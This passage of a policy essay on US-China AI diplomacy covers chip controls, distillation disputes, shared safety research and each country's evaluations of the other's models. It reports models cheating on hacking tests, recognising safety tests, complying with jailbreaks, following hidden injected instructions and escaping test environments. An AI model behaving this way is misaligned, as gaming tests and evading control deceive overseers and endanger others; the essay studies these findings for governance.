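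Guo called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. The AI passages the two governments published in September contain no promise about chips, so Guo's complaint must rest on broader pledges of stability or on something the presidents said in private. The ministry had also protested in October, when Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

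### The dispute over copied answers

Chip limits achieve less if Chinese companies can learn from American models. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Developers everywhere distil their own large models into smaller ones, and the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's wishes.

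In a memo before the May summit, Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July intensified the argument in Washington, where Fedasiuk argued for action in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026). On 8 September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory said that the companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their strategy.

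The figure of billions of tokens does not show how much the companies gained. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion would be less than a thousandth of the total. But a small set of carefully chosen answers can teach a model to reason better, and developers often use such sets late in training, when quality matters more than volume.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, as Chen and Li report. In July it had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models. But Chinese developers of open models often permit this, while the leading American companies forbid it. Chen and Li add that the advisory offered no evidence. Reuters has since reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated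 use of American models' output to train Chinese rivals, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). The review makes the practice hard to deny, though it does not prove that Beijing directed it.

The dispute over copying makes safety cooperation harder. An American company that wants to prevent it has reason to limit who can question its models and how much of the models' reasoning they can see. Chinese researchers would need both kinds of access to test the models for danger.

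### Whether controls defeat reassurance

Those who think chip controls defeat reassurance can use the theory of costly signals against Washington. The controls cost American companies sales, so they are more convincing evidence of American intentions than a friendly communiqué. They suggest to Beijing that the United States will accept economic losses to hold China back.

How much chip rules damage trust depends on whether China thinks a US government with no hostile aims would impose them too. In an earlier example, one matched step raised a state's belief in its rival's sincerity from 0.5 to 0.75. Suppose China thinks a sincere United States would impose the chip rule with a probability of 60 percent and an insincere one with a probability of 90 percent. After both the matched step and the rule, China's belief in US sincerity would be 0.67, so reassurance would be slower but still work.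 If China thought a sincere United States had only a 10 percent chance of imposing the rule, its belief would fall to 0.25, and it would trust Washington less than before the talks began.

Those who think controls and reassurance can coexist are in effect defending the higher figure. They can point out that the chip controls began years before the present dialogue, and that even a purely defensive country would want to keep its best chips away from a rival's army. O'Hanlon and Steinberg wanted both reassurance and resolve. There is also some support for this view in Shenzhen, where Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

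A warm welcome is limited evidence, because Xi also wanted tariff cuts and a successful summit. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told Ng that progress was easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls. He thought starting with easier issues could build trust, but Beijing would learn little about American intentions in AI from a deal on soybeans.

How much chip controls undermine cooperation probably depends on the kind of cooperation. For warnings about accidents, Beijing only has to believe that Washington wants to avoid accidents, and chip controls are no evidence against that. For a joint slowdown, Beijing has to believe that the United States will not use the agreement to keep China in second place, which the controls make much harder to believe. The controls also discourage the honesty that verification needs, because a Chinese company that told inspectors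 which foreign data centre it had used to train its model might lose access to it.

### What the talks have given away

The fear that talks lead to concessions has little support in the public record. The 2024 talks led only to the statement on nuclear weapons, which set the same limit for both countries, and Biden did not relax the chip controls in return. In January 2025 his administration issued a rule for licensing advanced chips worldwide. Trump's administration declined to enforce it and formally rescinded most of it in the November rule.

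In 2026 Washington agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel. According to SCSP, neither side agreed to slow anything down. Trump let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, but he announced this in December 2025, five months before he and Xi agreed to hold AI talks. Since the September summit, the US has tightened its controls. China has made no large concession either.

The sceptics have better evidence in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In November Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to it. Trump then suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News reports. If that is right, the wish for good relations weakened a control that sceptics consider vital. But Trump was speaking about the whole relationship, in which the trade truce matters most,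 and nothing suggests the AI dialogue caused the delay. Thorbecke had urged the two governments in early September to keep the AI talks separate from their economic contest, but they put the talks under the trade negotiations, which makes a trade-off between export controls and good relations more likely.

Talks can also give away information. An American expert who explains how to test a model's hacking ability may reveal how capable American models are, or help China improve its own. A delegation can reduce this risk by discussing its fears before its methods. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management despite the accusations of AI theft.

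Several former American officials think Washington gains from the exchange. Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, who both served in Barack Obama's White House, discussed the value of sustained dialogue in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), drawing on seven years of Track 2 talks. Jeannette Chu was the senior export control attaché in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, so she knows the case for controls well. According to Chow, she described dialogue as "self-preservation from a national security standpoint" because it shows Americans how China is developing AI and where it succeeds and fails. If she is right, Chinese sceptics have more reason than American ones to worry about what the talks reveal.

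## Whether shared research leads both governments to the same fears

Sceptics in Washington and Beijing distrust each other's motives more than each other's science. If American and Chinese researchers read the same papers and find the same faults in AI models, their governments may come to fear the same accidents, and each will then have its own reasons to prevent them. Reassurance and similar rules at home both depend partly on these shared fears, because a government is unlikely to copy a rival's precautions, or to see them as sincere, unless it recognises the danger they address.

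### How experts can change a government's mind

*Introduction* (Haas, 1992), which opens a journal issue on epistemic communities, defines one as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field that matters to policymakers. Its members, who need not be scientists, share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence and a practical purpose. Haas thought that members would withdraw from the policy debate if their beliefs about causes proved wrong, whereas an interest group would not.

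Such experts first gain influence when leaders face an unfamiliar technical problem and are unsure what is in their own interest. It often takes a crisis to make leaders ask for help. The experts explain the likely results of different policies, which can change what the leaders want. Some experts then take jobs in ministries and international bodies, where their ideas become routine. If members of one network advise two governments, the two may adopt similar policies with little bargaining.

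In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) applied the theory to nuclear rivals. American strategists and scientists had worked out a theory of arms control, including the surprising idea that defences against missiles could make war more likely. A country would have less to fear from striking first if it expected to shoot down most of the missiles its weakened enemy fired back. The American government based its negotiations on this arms control theory, the idea spread to the Soviet Union, and the two countries built it into their 1972 treaty on missile defences. Adler found that the American community was several factions with some common ground against shared opponents. This is encouraging for AI, where leading researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

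The main criticism of the theory is that governments choose which experts to heed. Adler's history also fits this criticism, because the American government chose the arms controllers over strategists who thought a nuclear war could be won. Haas conceded that leaders sometimes seek advice to justify what they already want. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, reviews further objections, including Ronald Krebs's suggestion that experts may reflect their own country's culture and strategic interests more than their profession. Cross replies that these communities vary in strength and expects the most cohesive and professional ones to have the most influence, but even those need someone in power to listen.

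Access works differently in a centralised state. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, studied an international community of disarmament advocates who had considerable success influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence in the 1980s. When the Soviet system opened up after 1989, they became freer to promote their ideas but less able to get them carried out. China today is closer to the older Soviet system, so a few well-placed scientists might achieve a great deal there. However, foreigners cannot easily tell whether an adviser has persuaded the leadership or has just been chosen by it to go abroad.

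If experts persuade governments, as the theory holds, official views should follow the evidence even when it is unwelcome. If the critics are right that governments choose their experts, official views should change mainly when leaders or their interests do.

### Who writes the common literature

The best-known shared document is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), summarises research on AI's capabilities, its risks and how to manage them, but makes no policy recommendations. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, is a Canadian computer scientist who has won the Turing Award, the field's highest honour.

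There seems to be no reliable count of AI safety papers that Americans and Chinese have written together, but the report's list of contributors gives a rough idea of who takes part. It names 33 writers besides the chair. One, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, works for a Chinese organisation, and at least ten work for American universities and institutes. Two of the 24 senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are at Tsinghua University, while at least nine are at American institutions. Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, reviewed the report, but no Chinese developer did.

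China is listed among the countries and organisations that nominated experts to the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report. The United States is not listed, and it declined to back the report's second edition after backing the first. The evidence of danger grew between the two editions. Bengio and colleagues report more use of AI in real cyberattacks, and more models that can tell a test from real use. American support nevertheless fell after a change of president, much as critics of the theory would predict. China's participation is not strong evidence for the theory either, because the panel gave only technical feedback and nominating experts does not commit Beijing to anything.

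Chinese institutions have begun to produce their own surveys. In November 2026 a group led by two Chinese scholars and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge published the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. Its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. Of the 40 notes in the first two chapters, on capabilities and risks, only three cite purely Chinese publications, while about half cite American ones. Chinese readers of this literature therefore get much of their evidence from the United States, and from the American companies that Beijing suspects of using safety as a weapon. The citations show that Chinese experts take the evidence seriously, but not that officials do. The survey also leaves out military AI, where the two countries' interests are furthest apart.

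Some of the shared documents come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings where senior scientists from China, the United States and other countries sign statements as individuals. In 2023 they called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). In Beijing in 2024 they proposed "red lines", including a ban on systems that copy themselves without permission. In London in April 2026 they warned that AI was lowering the expertise needed to misuse biology.

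The Singapore Consensus of 2025 is a research agenda. More than 100 participants, including researchers from American companies and Chinese universities, sorted safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after their release. Rivals can agree on such an agenda fairly easily because it commits nobody to slowing down.

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS, which met in Dubai in 2025, has produced a glossary of AI terms. The glossary is useful because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official who promises AI *anquan* could mean preventing accidents, stopping hackers or protecting the state. Experts can use it to agree on what they mean in a meeting, but ministries don't have to follow its definitions when they write regulations.

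The newest body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its first report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The panel has American and Chinese members, but the United States voted against appointing it. Beijing wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, so Washington can easily see even the panel's science as part of a Chinese project.

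### What a comparison of documents found

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, made the most systematic comparison of what the two countries say about AI risk. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, company policies and papers introducing new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. Researchers who read both languages went through the documents line by line and labeled 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American, with the risk or method of governance each discussed. Two of them then judged how far the countries agreed on each topic.

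| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Failure in unfamiliar conditions, bias, models that nobody can explain, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Evaluations, adversarial testing, external audits, licensing and registration, watermarks |
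| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, liability, controls on inputs, trial schemes |

The two countries agreed more about what could go wrong than about what to do. They agreed most on ordinary faults, such as unreliability, which any software maker would want to fix.

The method has some weaknesses. Siddiqui and colleagues did not calculate how consistently different readers would have marked the same passage. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has rescinded. The study therefore describes the situation in early 2024. Since then, Chinese guidance has moved closer to the Biden administration's concerns, while the Trump administration has moved away from many of them. Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

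### Five fears compared

**Loss of control.** In 2024 Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in China about models that copy themselves or evade human oversight, but far more discussion of the problem in the United States. The gap has since narrowed. The World Internet Conference survey states that nobody has rigorous scientific guarantees that a superintelligent system would remain controllable. It treats this danger as less immediate than fraud, false information and failures in critical systems, because there is less real-world evidence of it. Incidents in 2026 have added to that evidence. Besides the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, the German Marshall Fund lists Anthropic models that compromised three organisations in July, and later cases involving Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Because the cases include models from both countries, neither government can easily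 dismiss them as the rival's carelessness or propaganda.

The two governments' fears are probably closest on biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a similar worry in the second edition of TC260's framework, which warned that terrorists might use AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework's remedy was to keep sensitive material out of training data.

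Even on chemical and biological weapons, the two countries have defined the danger differently. Biden's order defined it by how much a model would help a weapon-maker beyond what the internet already offers. Siddiqui and colleagues examined a benchmark from a Chinese state think tank that treated hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model could pass that test by refusing blunt questions and still guide a patient expert through a difficult experiment. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft standard but then removed the passage, so China's concern was not yet firm.

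Both countries fear that criminals will use AI to write malicious software, but each also fears cyberattacks by the other. The American documents that Siddiqui and colleagues read include an order restricting investment that might improve the hacking abilities of "countries of concern". A Chinese planner reading it would conclude that Washington considers AI-assisted hacking dangerous mainly when other countries do it. Agreement on the danger therefore supports cooperation against criminals, but it also gives both governments a reason to build stronger cyber weapons.

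Beijing worries much more than Washington about **social stability**. CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI* describes detailed technical standards meant to stop chatbots from giving politically undesirable answers. The second TC260 framework also warned that AI was reducing the value of labour. American officials worry about jobs and propaganda too, and American developers have tested whether their models can manipulate people, a risk that Chinese documents discussed less. But Washington does not require chatbots to protect a ruling party. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report kept chapters on jobs and manipulation but dropped bias and privacy to concentrate on risks from the most advanced models. This narrower scope makes the report easier for both countries to accept, since their documents agreed least about privacy.

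Open-weight models pose the same danger to both countries, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. According to Sheehan and Singer, the second TC260 framework was the first authoritative Chinese text to discuss this danger. It warned that criminals could retrain open models and that a flaw in one model would spread to every product built on it, but it proposed little beyond better assessment of such flaws. Chinese companies depend on open release to win users abroad, so strong limits would be expensive for them. American officials also see these Chinese models as a commercial threat, so it is hard for Beijing to tell a safety warning from an attempt to protect American sales.

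The similarities may still be misleading. China Media Project, which studies Chinese political language, sees fundamental differences between the two countries' ideas of AI safety and disputes the growing Western belief that they are converging. The ambiguity of *anquan* supports this objection, since a text can adopt the foreign meaning of the word without giving up the domestic one. But the Chinese texts are now specific enough about biological weapons and escaped models that translation can't explain the resemblance on those subjects.

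### From research papers to official texts

Loss of control is the best test of the theory, because the idea started with researchers, and officials in both countries now use it. In 2024 the journal *Science* published a warning by 25 researchers that humanity could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI. They included Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and four academics at Chinese universities, among them Yao.

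Biden's 2023 order had already listed the ability to evade human control as a mark of a dangerous model. After Trump rescinded the order, California included loss of control in its own law, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice on frontier AI, and his office presented SB 53 as building on their report. That report set out the three categories of risk in the first International AI Safety Report: malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and effects on society as a whole. Two of its lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, later helped to write the international report's second edition. Singer also convenes unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts. The link between the research and the governor's advisers is therefore documented, but it is only an inference that their advice put loss of control into the law. Large developers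 already had safety policies that covered it, and legislators knew of those too.

The federal government returned to the idea in September 2026, when Bessent said that future talks with China could cover responses to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities, according to The Express Tribune. The same president was in office, but OpenAI's models had escaped from their test environment in July. That sequence fits Haas's account, in which leaders turn to experts after a shock. No public document shows which experts Bessent consulted or whether the incident changed his mind.

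On the Chinese side, the order of events is clear, but fewer links between them are visible. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him. MIRI is an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for hopeful quotations. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (August 2024), Sheehan judged that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied up with geopolitical competition. The second TC260 framework, of September 2025, put human control at the top of its principles for trustworthy AI and suggested "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. A year later, Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain "under human control",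 according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

Some of the people who helped spread the idea are known. The second framework's acknowledgements name leading Chinese laboratories and universities, as well as Alibaba and Huawei. Zeng co-led the World Internet Conference survey, whose passage on loss of control cites reports by OpenAI and Anthropic. Two other scientists who have spoken publicly about safety, Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen, were running state-backed laboratories when the newsletter *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* profiled them. These scientists were well placed to influence policy. But the survey does not represent any government's position, and no published evidence shows that a particular paper or dialogue persuaded TC260 or Xi.

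The party also had its own reason to adopt the idea. As Sheehan and Singer point out, an AI system that escapes human control also escapes the party's control. Party leaders have spent decades trying to control information, so they could recognise that threat without hearing about it from foreign scientists. The research probably gave officials examples and technical vocabulary, and the party's existing interests gave them a reason to use both. If so, Haas and his critics are each partly right, and the Chinese concern may be fairly durable because it doesn't depend on one group of advisers staying in favour.

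### Whether the money follows the fear

Spending is a better guide to a government's priorities than the fears it states. Congress gave the US AI Safety Institute up to $10 million for 2024. The Trump administration kept the institute but removed "safety" from its name. Bengio and colleagues report that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, and $10 million is 0.01% of $100 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, because companies pay for most safety research and other agencies also test models. Even so, public spending this low does not suggest that the US government considers loss of control an urgent threat.

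China has less to show in public. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) expect the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign safety institutes, to face substantial challenges at home. The association does not seem to have published a budget. Sheehan and Singer judged in late 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one, and that Beijing gave more weight to development than to risk in both words and actions.

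Staffing and law also suggest that Beijing's first concern is political control and Washington's is keeping its lead in AI. Trade negotiators run the AI dialogue for both governments. Beijing's binding rules concentrate on content, which matches its fear for social stability. Washington leaves binding rules on catastrophic risk to a few states and has used its strongest powers to keep chips and models away from China. The dangers that scientists in both countries describe seem to be a lower priority, although they now receive more official attention than they did in 2024.

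Two governments can also accept the same research and still act differently. Suppose both believe that six more months of testing would cut the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point, and value avoiding that catastrophe at 1,000. The testing is then worth 5 to each. A government that values the ground it would lose by waiting at 3 will test, and one that values it at 8 will not. Better research can change the estimate of how much testing reduces the risk, but it has little influence over how much a government thinks it would lose by coming second. Scientists can therefore expect to achieve most where caution requires giving up little. Keeping weapons knowledge out of training data, as TC260 recommends, is probably one such case, since few paying customers would miss it.

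## Whether each side can believe the other's tests of AI models

American and Chinese scientists can agree that a danger exists and still disagree about whether a particular model poses it. Settling that requires testing the model. Institutes in both countries have published tests of the other country's models. Some of the results differ widely, and bias is only one possible reason.

### Why honest testers disagree

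In July 2026 two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed it in one of ten attempts.

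Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt at a task like this, and the attempts are independent. Over many such tasks, a tester who allows one attempt at each will report a score of about 10 percent. A tester who allows ten attempts, and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds, will report about 65 percent, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. Both scores are correct, but the first is more useful to a company that wants a model that works reliably, and the second to a police force worried about a criminal who can keep trying.

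With small samples, the results also depend partly on luck. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The choice of scoring rule can also change a ranking. The most capable American models completed the same attack in six or seven attempts out of ten, far more reliably than Kimi K3, but under the any-success rule they would all tie with it.

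Developers and governments use different scoring rules. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* describes crediting the model with a step if it completed that step in any of three versions of the run. If a model completes a step 20 percent of the time, it gets credit 49 percent of the time under that rule. CAISI reports the share of all available steps that a model completed, which would be closer to 20 percent.

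Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to draw out a model's full ability. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics. Without the prompt, scores fell by 5 to 10 percent, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A tester who did not know about the prompt would have underrated the model in good faith. The software that lets a model use tools also affects scores, as does the limit on how much text the model may produce. CAISI thinks these two factors explain why its scores on a well-known programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

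Two testers may be testing different versions of a model. One may use the developer's online service while the other downloads the weights, perhaps in a compressed version that needs less computing power. The online service may have filters that the weights lack. If a model can solve 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks but its safeguards make it refuse a third of those it can solve, it scores 40 percent with the safeguards on and 60 percent with them off.

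Some models pass tests by cheating. CAISI found in its own records that models had searched the internet for the solutions to hacking puzzles. On one of its internal tests, models succeeded by cheating in at least 4 percent of the records, for example by crashing the target server when the task was to exploit a particular flaw in it. A laboratory that reads its records closely will report lower scores than one that relies on automatic marking.

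A test is also less informative when the model can recognise it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports work by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore that tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The laboratory used fictional scenarios, originally from Anthropic, that threaten a model's goals or continued operation. Over a few months, the Chinese models went from almost never recognising the test to recognising it nearly as often as American models did. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus recognised it close to 80 percent of the time. If models behave better when they notice a test, an American and a Chinese laboratory could get the same falsely reassuring result.

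### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and NIST now calls it CAISSI, to match the administration's term "super intelligence". Trump's AI Action Plan directs the center to evaluate Chinese frontier models.

| Published | Chinese model | Main American comparisons | Result |
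|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Best Chinese model so far, but only a modest advance on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 8 months behind the American frontier |
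| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Overall like an American model 6 months older, in hacking like one 4 months older |
| July 2026, with UK AISI | Kimi K3 | The strongest American models at hacking | Well below them, but above GLM-5.2 |

The first of these evaluations, which was also the harshest, covered 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some of them private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common "jailbreak" (wording meant to get past a model's refusals), compared with 8 percent for the American models. The DeepSeek model was also 12 times more likely than the American ones to be diverted from its task by instructions hidden in the material it was working on. Besides security, CAISI measured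 how often the models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's did so four times as often as the American ones.

In December CAISI found more mixed results for Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 40 on Cybench, a hacking test, compared with 73.5 for GPT-5, but it beat GPT-5 by 93.1 to 91.8 on a set of problems from school mathematics competitions.

The "8 months" for DeepSeek V4 comes from a statistical method that examiners use for school tests. CAISI (2026) gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that 400 more points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4's odds. On a task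 that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. V4's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 8 months earlier.

DeepSeek's own report had put V4 level with American models that were only two months old. Much of its disagreement with CAISI comes from the choice of tasks. V4 scored 96 or 97 percent on three mathematics tests, where GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. On CAISI's collection of difficult hacking puzzles, V4 scored 32 percent (estimated from a sample of the tasks) and GPT-5.5 scored 71. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs between computer languages, V4 scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI committed to its set of tests beforehand, so it did not pick the ones on which V4 did badly. But it weighted five fields equally, and a tester who gave mathematics more weight would have found a shorter lag.

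By the summer the results were more favourable to Chinese developers. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. However, it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and it never refused in ten trials that asked it to help develop a software attack. Kimi K3 then scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. But it did not achieve the most serious kind of attack, which gives the attacker control of the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest American models did so in an average of 20. The newest Chinese model in the series is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August.

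### Objections to the method and the motive

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the 2025 evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". He could have presented the results without that language. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, called the evaluation a "political hit piece disguised as science" and objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that it contained no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data. This is a fair complaint about the framing, but it doesn't refute the main security finding, because a model can be easy to misuse without having a backdoor.

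The comparison of 94 percent with 8 also has a weakness. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines rather than using the company's online service. CAISI cautioned in its later report on GLM-5.2 that a developer's service might give different results, especially on safeguards. The 94 percent therefore applies to people who run the model themselves, and DeepSeek's app might have refused more requests. For a government worried about misuse, running the weights is the better test, but it still understates the problem because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals altogether and wouldn't need a jailbreak.

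In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That figure and a lag of several months could both be true. When the best models get almost everything right on a test, the percentage gap between them has to be small, however far apart they are on harder work. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 3 percentage points on one of CAISI's mathematics tests and by 39 on hacking.

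Other Chinese commentary questions American motives. In September the magazine Wenhua Zongheng (2026) published a translation of a report on Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report recommended that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. The magazine's introduction said that the report did not represent objective facts and that its list of threats was ultimately meant to persuade the American government to suppress China. The think tank does not speak for CAISI, but a Chinese reader has grounds for seeing the same purpose in both, because one of the tasks NIST lists for CAISI is to help "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

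CAISI's independence is also in question at home. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal story that the White House had reined in the unit, and in August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that it had no leader. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". Because a hidden trigger could escape an ordinary test, a Chinese developer cannot answer this suspicion by passing more of them. Congress would need to say what kind of evidence could answer it.

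### Chinese tests of American models

The most detailed Chinese evaluation is the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which judged 18 models against the red and yellow lines the lab had drawn up with Concordia AI. Nine of the models were American, eight Chinese and one French. The tests covered seven dangers, including cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-copying.

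No model crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattack, but most crossed the one for persuading and manipulating people. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry.

DeepSeek's R1-0528 got the highest score for hacking, solving ten of the 40 tasks in Cybench (25 percent). OpenAI's o4-mini and two of Anthropic's Claude models each solved nine (22.5 percent). Each model tried each task only once, so a difference of one task doesn't show which model is better. The laboratory did not test OpenAI's or Anthropic's largest models of the time.

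*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated the work with eight Chinese and five American models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. It expanded the laboratory's test of unaided cyberattacks to 32 simulated environments. It also reported that training a model on data that was only 1 to 5 percent bad could make it dishonest on unrelated subjects. That finding is about AI in general, so developers in either country could use it.

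Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, reached much the same conclusion about jailbreaks as CAISI, using different tests. It tracks models from 15 developers in both countries. Its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* uses a "risk index" that combines what a model can do with how well it resists misuse. In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk in all four areas the report covers. Only those two families always scored above 80 out of 100 in resisting 31 kinds of jailbreak. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models had become riskier in three areas before improving.

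China also has newer tests that draw on official science. One is *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Its contributors include Zeng Yi, who had warned the UN Security Council about extinction.

American readers can question the independence of Chinese testers, just as Chinese readers question CAISI's. The Shanghai laboratory depends on the state. Concordia wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Z.ai, whose models are among those an independent monitor would need to judge. But testers everywhere need some contact with developers, and CAISI relies on American companies to switch off their safeguards for its tests, so such ties are a reason to check results rather than dismiss them.

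### One model in two laboratories

DeepSeek's R1-0528 offers the clearest comparison, because the Shanghai laboratory and CAISI both tested it in 2025 on benchmarks of the same name.

| Test of DeepSeek R1-0528 | Shanghai AI Lab | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
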